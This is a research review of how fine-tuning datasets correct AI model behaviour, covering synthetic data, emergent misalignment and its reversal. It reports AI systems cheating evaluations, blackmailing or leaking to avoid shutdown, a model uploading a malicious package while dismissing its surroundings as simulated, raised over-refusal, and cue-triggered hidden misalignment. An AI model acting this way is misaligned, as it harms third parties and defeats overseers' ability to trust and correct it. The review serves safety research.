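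Correcting larger models can take far more computing power. Chen and colleagues gave each of twelve automated researchers eight H100 processors for a week to correct ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion weights. That comes to more than 16,000 processor-hours per model, not counting the machines that scored the results. A maintainer short of both computing power and labels can't do the same.

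The automated search also requires several good existing benchmarks for the failure. Building them takes human judgement, and Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. A newly discovered defect has no benchmarks, so the maintainers with forty prompts would have to begin with something like A3.

### When the writer is wrong

When a model writes training data, it may include its own mistakes, and these can affect more than the subject they concern. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The original model gave acceptable answers to more than 95% of the test questions. After training on wrong career advice, it gave many more harmful or hostile answers, including to questions about its view of the world and everyday dealings with other people. The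 advice in those datasets was wrong by design, so the results don't show what occasional mistakes would do. But a model with a consistent bias could introduce the same fault into thousands of the examples it writes, and nobody reads them all.

Checking the data with another model helps less when both models miss the same flaws. In the difficult advice pipeline, Claude writes the scenario, answers it and corrects the answer. Claude models also judged the results of A3 and ran the Petri audits. If they all rate slightly evasive answers as wise, the training data will contain such answers and the audits will score them well. Human raters from outside the company could detect this at modest cost by reviewing a sample of the answers.

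The ban on learning from a stronger model removes one source of such errors, because the target model supplies its own answers. But the ban can also preserve the target's existing faults. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without pressure, can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has.

An automated researcher may also look for ways around the rules. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and in ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the agents made little effort to hide these attempts, and the monitor was itself a Claude model.

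### Evidence from one company

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Claude models did most of the writing and judging. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training systems that they haven't documented. The ABC project, in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the examples, shows that the general idea works with another company's model, but it tested multiple-choice answers rather than how a model behaves when tempted to misbehave.

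*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) is the closest to a replication of the advice results. Lowet is an Anthropic fellow, and Kurzeja is independent. They first trained small open models on examples of refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but the effect carried over poorly to new jailbreaks. They then adapted the advice pipeline, with Claude Opus 5 as the writer, and added fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The resulting dataset had about 18,000 documents, or 45 million tokens, making it fifteen times the size of the original advice set, and it contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

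They used a better control than most, running the same pipeline on a handbook about careful work, which contained no ethical principles, to produce a second dataset of similar size. They trained a small LoRA adapter on each dataset, then subtracted the second adapter from the first to remove whatever the two had in common, such as tone and format. The resulting adapter almost eliminated leaking in staged dilemmas where a model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid shutdown. It also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks spread over several turns. The main results come from Qwen3.5-4B, and the effects on three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable.

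The correction also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. The handbook data contained nothing harmful, yet it made the model refuse less and left it more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The ethical content therefore explains the gains better than the polish of Claude's prose does. Anyone who generates synthetic data for an innocent purpose, such as teaching a model to work more carefully, would do well to retest the model's safety after training.

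## The case for broad, large-scale training data

When a model writes the training examples, a corrective dataset no longer has to be small, and supporters of broad training think it shouldn't be. They argue that a small dataset corrects only the failures its writers thought of. When people use the model in ways the writers didn't consider, it falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Suppose a team trains a model not to agree with false claims in conversation. Months later, while filling in a hospital spreadsheet on its own, the model copies a wrong dose from a doctor's note without comment. Better-written examples would not have prevented this, because nobody on the team had thought of that use. On this view, the best protection is to train on so many kinds of situation that a new one will probably resemble something the model has already seen.

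The blackmail by Claude 4 models fits this account, since their safety data covered chat but hardly any use of software tools. Kutasov and colleagues note that similar data had been enough for earlier models, which people used mainly for chat. Companies keep adding new kinds of reinforcement learning tasks to make models more capable, so safety data that covers a model's uses this year may not cover them next year.

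### Changing what the model falls back on

If a model reverts to pretraining in situations its safety data doesn't cover, developers can try to change what it reverts to. Kutasov and colleagues did this with stories and documents instead of conversations. They gave a pretrained model Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had it write fiction about an AI that follows the constitution. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other staged dilemmas. The researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of this fiction, then on ordinary chat transcripts so that it could hold a conversation. It misbehaved significantly less often than a pretrained model trained only on the transcripts.

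They then built a much larger collection of documents that discuss the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes. One subtype might be a French podcast about doubts over AI progress. Claude drafted several documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude revised them. They told Claude to include some neutral and critical documents, and to avoid names such as Chen and Sarah to reduce repetition.

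The researchers also turned the same material into questions and answers, but models trained on that version recalled the constitution less well. They think this is because a model gets most of its facts from documents and learns from chat mainly how to use them. Training it to state unfamiliar facts in chat may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

A further set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, showed characters setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Many of the stories narrated the character's thoughts. Adding the stories to the documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

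Training on a large set of documents, with an emphasis on such fiction, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result is not directly comparable to the seemingly better one from ethical advice, because those experiments began with a finished assistant and averaged three tests. The document experiments used a pretrained model with only light chat training, and the figures above are for blackmail alone.

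Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which is evidence that they had not just learned to recite it without acting on it. However, the trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the character they had read about.

The benefit also lasted through further training. The researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. The three document-trained versions kept their advantage, and the reinforcement learning improved them further. This was a fairly easy test, since both kinds of training encouraged good conduct. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

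### What two large recipes contain

Few companies publish their full post-training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives exact counts for a version that reasons at length before it answers. These are the totals by subject for the model with 7 billion weights:

| Kind of data | SFT examples | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | 956,835 | 40,646 |
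| Code | 669,354 | 23,384 |
| Chat and instruction-following | 448,769 | 65,314 |
| Many languages | 98,597 | 4,078 |
| Safety | 89,642 | 11,881 |
| Other and general collections | 5,271 | 54,697 |
| Total | 2,268,468 | 200,000 |

Reinforcement learning followed, with roughly 100,000 prompts in maths, code, instruction-following and general chat.

Most of the 2.27 million SFT examples teach capabilities. Maths, science and code make up 72% of them, while safety makes up 4%. The total is therefore poor evidence that teaching a model to behave well takes millions of examples, but the safety portion alone is still more than a thousand times the size of the PALMS dataset.

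The total also overstates the variety of the examples, because the developers kept up to 16 different answers to many of the prompts. If every prompt in the largest maths collection appeared 16 times, its 752,997 examples would contain only about 47,000 distinct problems.

*Jais 2* describes an even larger set, with more than 20 million SFT examples before the 200,000 preference pairs. Many of these examples cover the different ways people write Arabic. Someone in Casablanca may write to the model in formal Arabic, or in the Moroccan dialect using either Arabic or Latin letters, and a model that handles one of these well can fail on another. The set includes 458,000 examples for Moroccan Arabic and 1.85 million for Egyptian. The developers also turned each pair of translated sentences into several examples by reversing the direction of translation and rewording the request, so here too the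 number of examples grew faster than the amount of distinct content.

Both recipes include small datasets for narrow behaviours. The Jais developers used a few thousand examples to teach the model to follow its system prompt, and the Olmo developers used 290 prompts about the model's identity. A developer can specify such behaviours fairly completely, so a small dataset may cover them even when the rest of the recipe has millions of examples.

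### Which abilities improve with more data

The older studies of small datasets found that manner levels off early while reasoning keeps improving. In 2024, Raghavendra and colleagues fitted their test scores with a power law:

$$\text{score} \approx a\,n^{b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and task. In an invented case, $b = 0.1$ and 1,000 examples give a score of 40%. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the score by about 1.26, so 10,000 examples give about 50% and 100,000 give about 63%. The curve has no plateau, but each further increase by that factor requires ten times as much data as the last. The curve must eventually stop fitting, because no score can exceed 100%. The fits describe skills such as maths and coding, and they are weak evidence about behaviours such as blackmail.

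More recent work suggests that the plateau depends on the training method as well as the ability. *Jais 2* reports that instruction-following stopped improving when the developers only added more SFT data. The Olmo developers took a model that had already completed SFT and gave it more SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, and its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used the same answers as the preferred half of DPO pairs, with much worse answers from a tiny model as the other half, the average rose to 72.9. *Olmo 3* suggests that the stronger model's answers were no longer good enough to imitate, but that the contrast between good and bad answers was still informative.

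Reinforcement learning kept helping for longer. The developers trained a model with 32 billion weights for 750 steps, then extended the run to 2,300. Its score on IFBench, which tests kinds of instruction that the model has not practised, rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and had not fully levelled off when they ran out of computing power. This result comes from longer training rather than new prompts, but it shows that an ability can stop improving under one method and still improve a lot under another.

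The best evidence on how dataset size affects conduct again comes from Kutasov and colleagues. Training on more than 300 million tokens, mostly from documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. They plot the results but don't fit a formula. The smaller datasets also had a slightly different mix of documents, though the researchers doubt that this affected the results much.

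General post-training doesn't reliably improve safety as a side effect. The small Olmo reasoning model's safety score rose from 65.8 after SFT to 70.7 at the end of post-training, although the reinforcement learning had no separate safety prompts. The score of the large version that answers without lengthy reasoning fell from 92.1 to 89.5.

### Bad examples in large collections

Large collections also contain many doubtful examples. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to check five open preference datasets. In four of them, the model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the recorded preferences. For UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, that means 12,000 to 18,000 disputed labels. Many of these labels may be harmless, because the reward model also makes mistakes and some pairs contain two nearly identical answers. Still, Djuhera and colleagues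 built a filtered mixture 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets, and it gave better results on the main benchmarks.

The number of disputed labels matters less than whether they share a pattern. Random errors mostly weaken the training signal, but if the labeller favoured confident answers, the model learns to sound confident.

### A failure that broad training missed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.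 Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

The company had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its tests before release. None of those tests included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted limits. Advocates of broad training predict that models will meet unlisted situations like this one.

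The training of Mythos 5 also provides some evidence for the remedy. Anthropic built a few training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic released it because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers that decision a mistake.

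In a later experiment, the researchers resumed Mythos 5's reinforcement learning from its halfway point with a wider range of alignment tasks. A model graded the severity of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average score was 5.2 at the halfway point, 4.1 in the released model, and 2.8 in the version trained on the wider range of tasks.

Newer Claude models also did better on this measure, even though nobody at the company had been tracking the fault closely while training them. This suggests that broad training can reduce faults its designers haven't identified, but the cause is uncertain because so many things changed between models. In simulated versions of the security exercise, the two newer models still did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

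This happened even though Anthropic had far more training data than most developers could assemble, which is the case against scale. Some of that data may have contributed to the problem. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes involved computer tasks with mock websites, some of which had no working solution, and the model tried tactics such as guessing large numbers of passwords. The behaviour became less common during training, so the training probably didn't reward it consistently, and Anthropic found no single root cause. But at that rate, a run of a million episodes would contain about 250 such cases, which nobody would notice without searching for them.

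Searching for such incidents is also difficult. The company's first search missed one of the four. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

### Small and large sets compared

Computing time rises steeply with scale. After major improvements to their software, the Olmo developers needed seven days on five eight-processor machines for one pass of reinforcement learning. That is about 6,700 processor-hours, compared with about four for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's preference training.

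| | Small set | Large, broad set |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The situations its authors thought of, and others that the model treats as similar | Far more situations, but still only kinds that a person or a model proposed |
| Cost | Mostly expert time; training may take hours on one processor | Thousands of processor-hours for a single stage, plus the cost of producing the data |
| Speed of repair | Hours or days once the examples exist | Often weeks, because a new mixture can affect every other ability |
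| Ease of inspection | One person can read all of it | People can read samples and must leave the rest to automatic filters |
| Risk of bad examples | Each one has a large effect, but a careful reader can find it | One alone does little, but the same fault can recur thousands of times unnoticed |

The choice between a small dataset and a broad one depends on what the model will do. If a model only answers questions about a company's products, its developers can probably list most of the ways it will go wrong, and a small dataset is cheaper and easier to check. An assistant that works alone for hours with access to email and payment systems will meet situations that nobody listed. A small dataset may still fix a particular fault in such an assistant, but that fix is weak evidence that the assistant is safe to run unsupervised.

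### Variety or volume

Even if all of this is right, hundreds of millions of tokens may not be necessary. Large collections are usually more varied than small ones, and they may help because of their variety rather than their size. The results from LIMA and from the ethical advice set, which matched a far larger set of staged temptations, both support this explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two more directly. They started with reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak, usually with a short system prompt or none. They then made new versions that kept the users' messages but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools, though no task required the tools. When training included some of these versions, the model's conduct in the staged dilemmas improved faster over the same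 number of training steps, even though the model acted alone in the dilemmas and all the training tasks were conversations.

The reported gain was small but significant. The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so we can't tell which helped. Some of the new system prompts also described circumstances in which the harmful request might seem acceptable, which made the right answer harder to see. Part of the gain may therefore have come from harder examples.

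*Olmo 3* reports a similar result for ordinary abilities. Reinforcement learning on instruction-following alone made the model better at following instructions but worse at general chat. Training on a mixture of subjects improved instruction-following by about the same amount without making chat worse. The model earned less reward during the mixed training, yet did as well or better on separate tests. The developers suggest that the variety made it harder for the model to exploit the quirks of any one scoring method.

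The developers also tested different kinds of SFT data by adding up to 100,000 examples of one kind at a time to a base set of 100,000. Adding one set of instruction-following examples raised the instruction-following score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Of the five additions, only a collection of checked reasoning problems clearly improved maths. The kinds of data are therefore not interchangeable. But the developers don't report adding another 100,000 examples like those in the base set, so the test doesn't show how much scores would have changed from volume alone.

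Anthropic's other results also don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. The larger document collections had more text and probably more variety, and the improved version of Mythos 5 was trained on more alignment tasks and a wider range of them. A direct test would compare training on 300 million tokens written across ten types of document with training on 300 million written across a hundred types, then repeat the comparison with 30 million tokens each. If the hundred types gave better results at both sizes and the larger sets added little, variety would account for most of the benefit.

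The evidence so far favours varied data for changing a model's conduct, but variety requires a minimum amount of data. One document for each of 4,000 subtypes, at the further stories' average length of 2,500 tokens, comes to 10 million tokens. That is a small dataset for a laboratory but far more than a few people could write by hand.

People with fewer resources can use the easiest part of the method, which is to vary the setting in which each prompt appears. The maintainers with forty prompts could place each one in five settings, such as after a long system prompt, alongside a list of unused tools, or in the middle of an unrelated task. This would give them 200 examples, and they would need to revise the right answer only where the setting changes it.

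## Whether small corrections restore old behaviour or teach new behaviour, and how long they last

Two hundred examples may be far more than the maintainers need if an earlier version of their model handled the same forty prompts well. In that case, later training suppressed behaviour the model had already learned, and the correction only has to restore it. If no version ever handled the prompts well, the correction has to teach the behaviour from scratch, which probably takes more data. An easy way to tell the two cases apart is to run the prompts on the model as it stood before its last round of fine-tuning. The same distinction matters when reading published results, because the most striking ones with very little data come from restoring behaviour that developers had already taught.

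### One example after a loss of safety

The experiments in *Safety at One Shot* began with chat models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned the models in ways that weakened those refusals, then tried to repair each model by training it ten times on a single example, which took as little as one or two minutes of processor time. In the example, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant declines and tells the user to follow security guidelines. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that each model answered.

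| Model | Originally | After training on harmful answers | After repair | After training on dialogue summaries | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 45.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 33.9 | 10.3 |

The fourth and fifth columns of figures are closer to what an ordinary developer would encounter. Training on the harmless task of summarising everyday conversations weakened the refusals of all three models. No model's summarising score fell by more than 0.3 points after the repair.

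The models' final levels of harmfulness are the best evidence that the example restored old behaviour rather than teaching new behaviour. All three models received the same example, so if it had taught them to refuse, Mistral should have become about as safe as Llama. Instead, Mistral and Qwen returned only to near their own starting levels and still answered many harmful requests. Mistral finished seven points below its starting level, so the example may also have taught it a little.

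In one example from a public safety dataset, the user writes "Tell me something bad" and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question. This is hardly a refusal and contains no information about what is harmful, but training on it also brought Llama 3.1 from 95.5% to zero. The model must have already learned which requests to refuse. As a rough comparison, the 13 refusals in LIMA's dataset were not enough for a pretrained model with no earlier safety training.

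### Why one example might be enough

*Safety at One Shot* explains the result through the gradient, which is the set of weight changes that training computes from an example. For each weight matrix, the gradient is a matrix of the same shape. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple patterns and gives each one a strength $\sigma_i$, with the strongest first. The share of the gradient that the top $k$ patterns account for is

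$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2}$$

where $n$ is the total number of patterns. If a matrix had three patterns with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the first would account for 9/11 of the gradient, or 82%. The matrices in Llama 3.1 can have thousands of patterns, but the top 20 accounted for 92% of the gradient from a safety example. A matrix that a few patterns dominate in this way is approximately low-rank, like the product of thin matrices in LoRA.

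Different refusals also seem to push the weights in similar directions. The researchers compared the gradients of three general refusals with the average gradient over their whole set of safety examples. The overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. One refusal would therefore have much the same effect as the full set. The researchers add that the strongest patterns in the safety gradients point in nearly the opposite direction to those from harmful training, so a small step along them cancels much of the damage.

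These measurements are weaker evidence than they look. Each token in a text adds at most one pattern to a matrix's gradient, so a text of 30 tokens produces at most 30 patterns, whatever its subject. The overlap would also be high for any example if the average gradient covered nearly every direction. Repeating both measurements on text unrelated to safety, such as a recipe, would show how much of the effect is particular to safety. A more direct test changed the weights only along the strongest patterns. According to the main text, 20 patterns were enough to restore safety, while according to the appendix, refusals nearly matched their original level with 50.

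The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, larger models need no more training steps. The number of steps grows in proportion to

$$r\cdot\frac{\ell}{\mu}\cdot\log\frac{\mathcal{L}_0-\mathcal{L}^{*}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $r$ measures how many directions matter to the loss, $\ell$ limits how sharply the loss curves, and $\mu$ describes how steep the loss remains when it is still far from its minimum. $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the starting loss, $\mathcal{L}^{*}$ is the lowest possible loss, and $\varepsilon$ is how close training has to get to that minimum. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. Consistent with this, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes. But the proof concerns only the loss on the training example, so it doesn't explain the surprising result that learning to refuse one request makes a model refuse 330 others.

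### What "one example" leaves out

The example came from a search. The researchers collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and had the original Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal to each. They then looked for the example that would minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(w)}\right) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{task}}} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\theta^{*}}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(w)}\right)$$

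together with a small term that keeps the search stable. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one model's output probabilities differ from another's, and $\pi_{\theta(w)}$ is the model after repair with the chosen example $w$. The first term compares the repaired model with the original, $\pi_{\theta_0}$, on harmful prompts. The second compares it with the fine-tuned model, $\pi_{\theta^{*}}$, on the task that the user wanted it to learn. A good example therefore brings back the original refusals and leaves the new skill alone.

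This search requires the original model, which a team that downloaded someone else's fine-tuned copy may not have. Such a team can still use the published example, since the researchers used the same one on every open model. No example has been published for flattery, and a similar search would require an earlier version of the model that didn't flatter, which many teams have never had.

An ordinary refusal example removes most of the harmful behaviour even without the search. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the damaged model answered 95.2% of harmful requests. Repairing it with a single example lowered that rate to 7.4% on average, with a range of 0.6% to 16.4% depending on which of 11 categories, such as malware, fraud and privacy, the example came from. The choice of example still mattered, because three general refusals lowered the rate to between zero and 0.3%.

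GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on ten examples instead of one because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten. This was enough to reduce the rate from 96.4% to zero.

### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

All of these tests concern harmful requests, but a model can also start to behave badly on harmless ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws made it praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad conduct that results from training on a narrow kind. Training OLMo 3 on wrong career advice similarly made it hostile on other subjects.

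In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that fine-tuning can also reverse emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on flawed code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers to 44 test prompts were misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%.

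The exact number of examples is uncertain. The text gives 120, but 35 steps in batches of four would use 140, and a summary table lists misalignment as fully suppressed after 200. All three figures are small compared with the 6,000 examples of flawed code that caused the misalignment. On a wider set of misconduct, however, some behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

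Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits restoration. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal features before and after the bad training. A feature they call the toxic persona, which normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, had become much more active. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, the model learned many characters from its pretraining text, and training on flawed code made one of the worse ones more prominent. A few correct answers can reduce that prominence because the bad training did not remove the ordinary assistant character.

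They don't claim that light fine-tuning will correct every kind of misconduct. The cause in this case was recent, narrow and already known. By contrast, a model that flatters because human raters rewarded flattery throughout its post-training may have no earlier honest behaviour to restore.

### Recovery that depended on longer answers

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how well such repairs last by alternating bad and good training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. At intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

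In the first experiment, misalignment fell sharply within 40 safe examples and stayed low when the researchers returned to the risky advice, as though the model had become resistant to it. This looked even more impressive than OpenAI's repair, but the researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They repeated the experiment with safe answers adjusted to a similar length.

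The repeat supports a narrower conclusion than the abstract suggests. Rao and colleagues write in the abstract that rapid realignment largely disappeared once the lengths matched, but their caption to the figure for the length-matched runs describes "a trend of re-alignment soon after data normalization". They also conclude from this figure that a realigned model can become misaligned again. Matching the lengths therefore removed the apparent immunity. It is less clear that it slowed the recovery, although Rao and colleagues attribute the earlier pattern largely to length.

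Length could plausibly matter for two reasons. Forty long answers contain more training text than forty short ones, so the number of examples understates the amount of correction. A model that learns to write at length may also add the warnings and qualifications that a judge rewards, without any deeper change. The study covers only one model and doesn't separate these explanations, but it gives a good reason to match answer lengths in any comparison of this kind, including OpenAI's.

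The repair example in *Safety at One Shot* is one short refusal, so longer answers can't explain the results. It also seems unlikely that the model simply learned to say very little, because after the repair Llama-2-7B-Chat matched its original score on MT-Bench, which rewards full answers.

### Strong, weak and costly realignment

Other studies from 2026 disagree about how easy realignment is. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 kinds of data. They misaligned a separate model on each kind, then fine-tuned each model on good answers of every kind in turn.

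The misalignment had spread mostly to prompts with the same task. A model that learned to tutor badly in medicine also tutored badly in finance, but its critiques were less affected. Training on most kinds of good answers reduced misalignment to almost nothing on 240 prompts across 29 subjects, whichever task had caused it. Each kind of data had 4,100 training prompts, so this is better evidence that realignment spreads widely than that it needs few examples.

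Askin and colleagues also used ordinary prompts to train student models on a teacher model's output or probabilities. An aligned teacher brought misaligned students back almost to their original level of alignment. This could work even with the text that had misaligned them, if the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Misaligned teachers passed on only some of their misaligned behaviour. Among Llama models, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time and their students between 57.6% and 71.5%, depending on the method.

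The researchers suggest that restoring good behaviour is easier than corrupting it because the models had already received extensive safety training. This may be right, but the comparison favours restoration because the researchers filtered misaligned answers out of the bad teachers' text before training students on it, but kept everything the good teachers wrote.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They tried to repair deliberately misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with preference datasets of 500 and 950 items, then tested the repaired models on 1,900 unsafe questions. Most repairs were partial. DPO generally restored the most safety, but it also notably reduced Llama's general ability. Gemma 2 had resisted most attempts to misalign it, and some kinds of repair then made it less safe than before.

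In a further test on Llama, Zhang and colleagues alternated damage and repair for five rounds. Each repair still worked, but the model tended to be slightly less safe after each repair than after the previous one, and its general ability declined modestly. Their results also confirm that small amounts of data can undo safety training.

Hundreds of preference pairs had less effect than one refusal. This may be partly because the preferred answer in many preference datasets is only less harmful than the alternative, so it gives a vaguer lesson than a plain refusal does. The two studies also damaged their models differently and used different tests.

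Another difficulty is that emergent misalignment doesn't always appear. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The models also mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early may prevent some of the misalignment. However, Rao and colleagues and Askin and colleagues both produced strong effects in models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The training data may explain the difference, since OpenAI found more misalignment from bad advice than from flawed code. A quick recovery means little if the model was barely misaligned, so studies of realignment need to report how misaligned the model was before and after correction in each run.

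### How deep a correction goes

A model that passes its tests right after a correction may fail them after its next round of training. The likelihood depends partly on what the correction changed.

Safety training may act mainly on the first few words of an answer. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024, and Rao and colleagues cite it as a reason to expect such training to be fragile. If a model has learned to begin with "I can't help with that" but little about what to do later in an answer, any training that makes another opening more likely also makes the harmful continuation more likely. The token counts from the URIAL study are consistent with Qi's conclusion, since the largest differences between pretrained and tuned models were in words such as "sorry".

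Results in *Safety at One Shot* partly support this. After ordinary fine-tuning to write database queries, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 15.4% of harmful requests, up from none before. When the fine-tuning used an existing method that limits how far training can change the first tokens of an answer, the rate was 3.3%, so protecting those tokens prevented most of the increase.

But the single-example repair seems to change more than the opening of a response. In one experiment, the researchers had damaged the models so that they began with a refusal and then answered the harmful request anyway. Their first words were already right, so a repair that affected only the opening would not have helped. Llama's rate of harmful answers still fell from 96.4% to zero, and Mistral's fell from 100% to 19.2%.

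Jiaming Ji and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2025. They argued that alignment is elastic, meaning that tuned models tend to return towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and that this tendency grows with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data. A small correction would then be vulnerable, because it uses only a few hundred examples while pretraining uses trillions of tokens, and later training on an unrelated task does nothing to reinforce it.

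Elasticity is hard to reconcile with the quick recoveries above. If models always tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour, bad conduct should be easy to induce and hard to remove. Rao and colleagues suggest that full post-training may change this tendency, so that the model reverts to assistant behaviour instead. They observed that safe advice produced smaller gradients than risky advice, perhaps because the model needed to change less to give it. But the safe answers were also longer in their original data, which could affect the size of the gradients.

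In a much simpler model, a trained preference was easier to break than to restore, at least by steering. Askin and colleagues pretrained a small network on artificial sequences where every prompt had two valid answers, then trained it to prefer one of them. Adding a single direction to the network's internal state cut the share of preferred answers from 96% to 23%. After they trained the network towards the other answer, subtracting the same direction raised the share of originally preferred answers only from 55% to 64%.

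Few of these studies test whether a small correction survives months of unrelated updates, which is the kind of durability that matters most to a maintainer. *Safety at One Shot* measures models immediately after repair. Anthropic's constitution training kept its advantage through reinforcement learning that encouraged the same conduct, but it used far more data. FORGE constrains later repairs to protect earlier ones, but ordinary fine-tuning does not enforce those constraints.

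### Whether the fault has gone or is only hidden

A correction can also appear to last because nobody tries the prompts that would expose the fault. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on flawed code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The largest set had at least fifty times as many examples as OpenAI used for its repair. The models could then pass the standard test questions, such as how to make money quickly. But misalignment returned when the researchers told them to answer in a Python code template, which resembled the flawed code from their earlier training.

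Mixing good data with the bad from the start had a similar effect. With the code template, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when flawed code made up a fifth of its training data, and 25.0% when it made up nine-tenths. On the standard test, which doesn't use the template, the rate stayed below 0.4% in both cases, so the results hardly showed how much flawed code a model had been trained on.

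The cue can be a harmless topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. After this training, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, which does not mention fish, was no worse than before.

A third remedy was to state in the training prompts that the bad behaviour was acceptable in that setting, so that the model wouldn't learn it as a general trait. This also produced models that behaved well on standard questions. Yet a prompt similar in form to the training prompts could still trigger the bad behaviour, even if its meaning was the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem without eliminating it.

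Dubiński and colleagues see some value in these remedies, which often removed misconduct in ordinary conversation and made it less common even when the cue was present. The experiments are small and artificial, but they suggest that a correction can teach a model to misbehave only when the cue is present, rather than to stop altogether.

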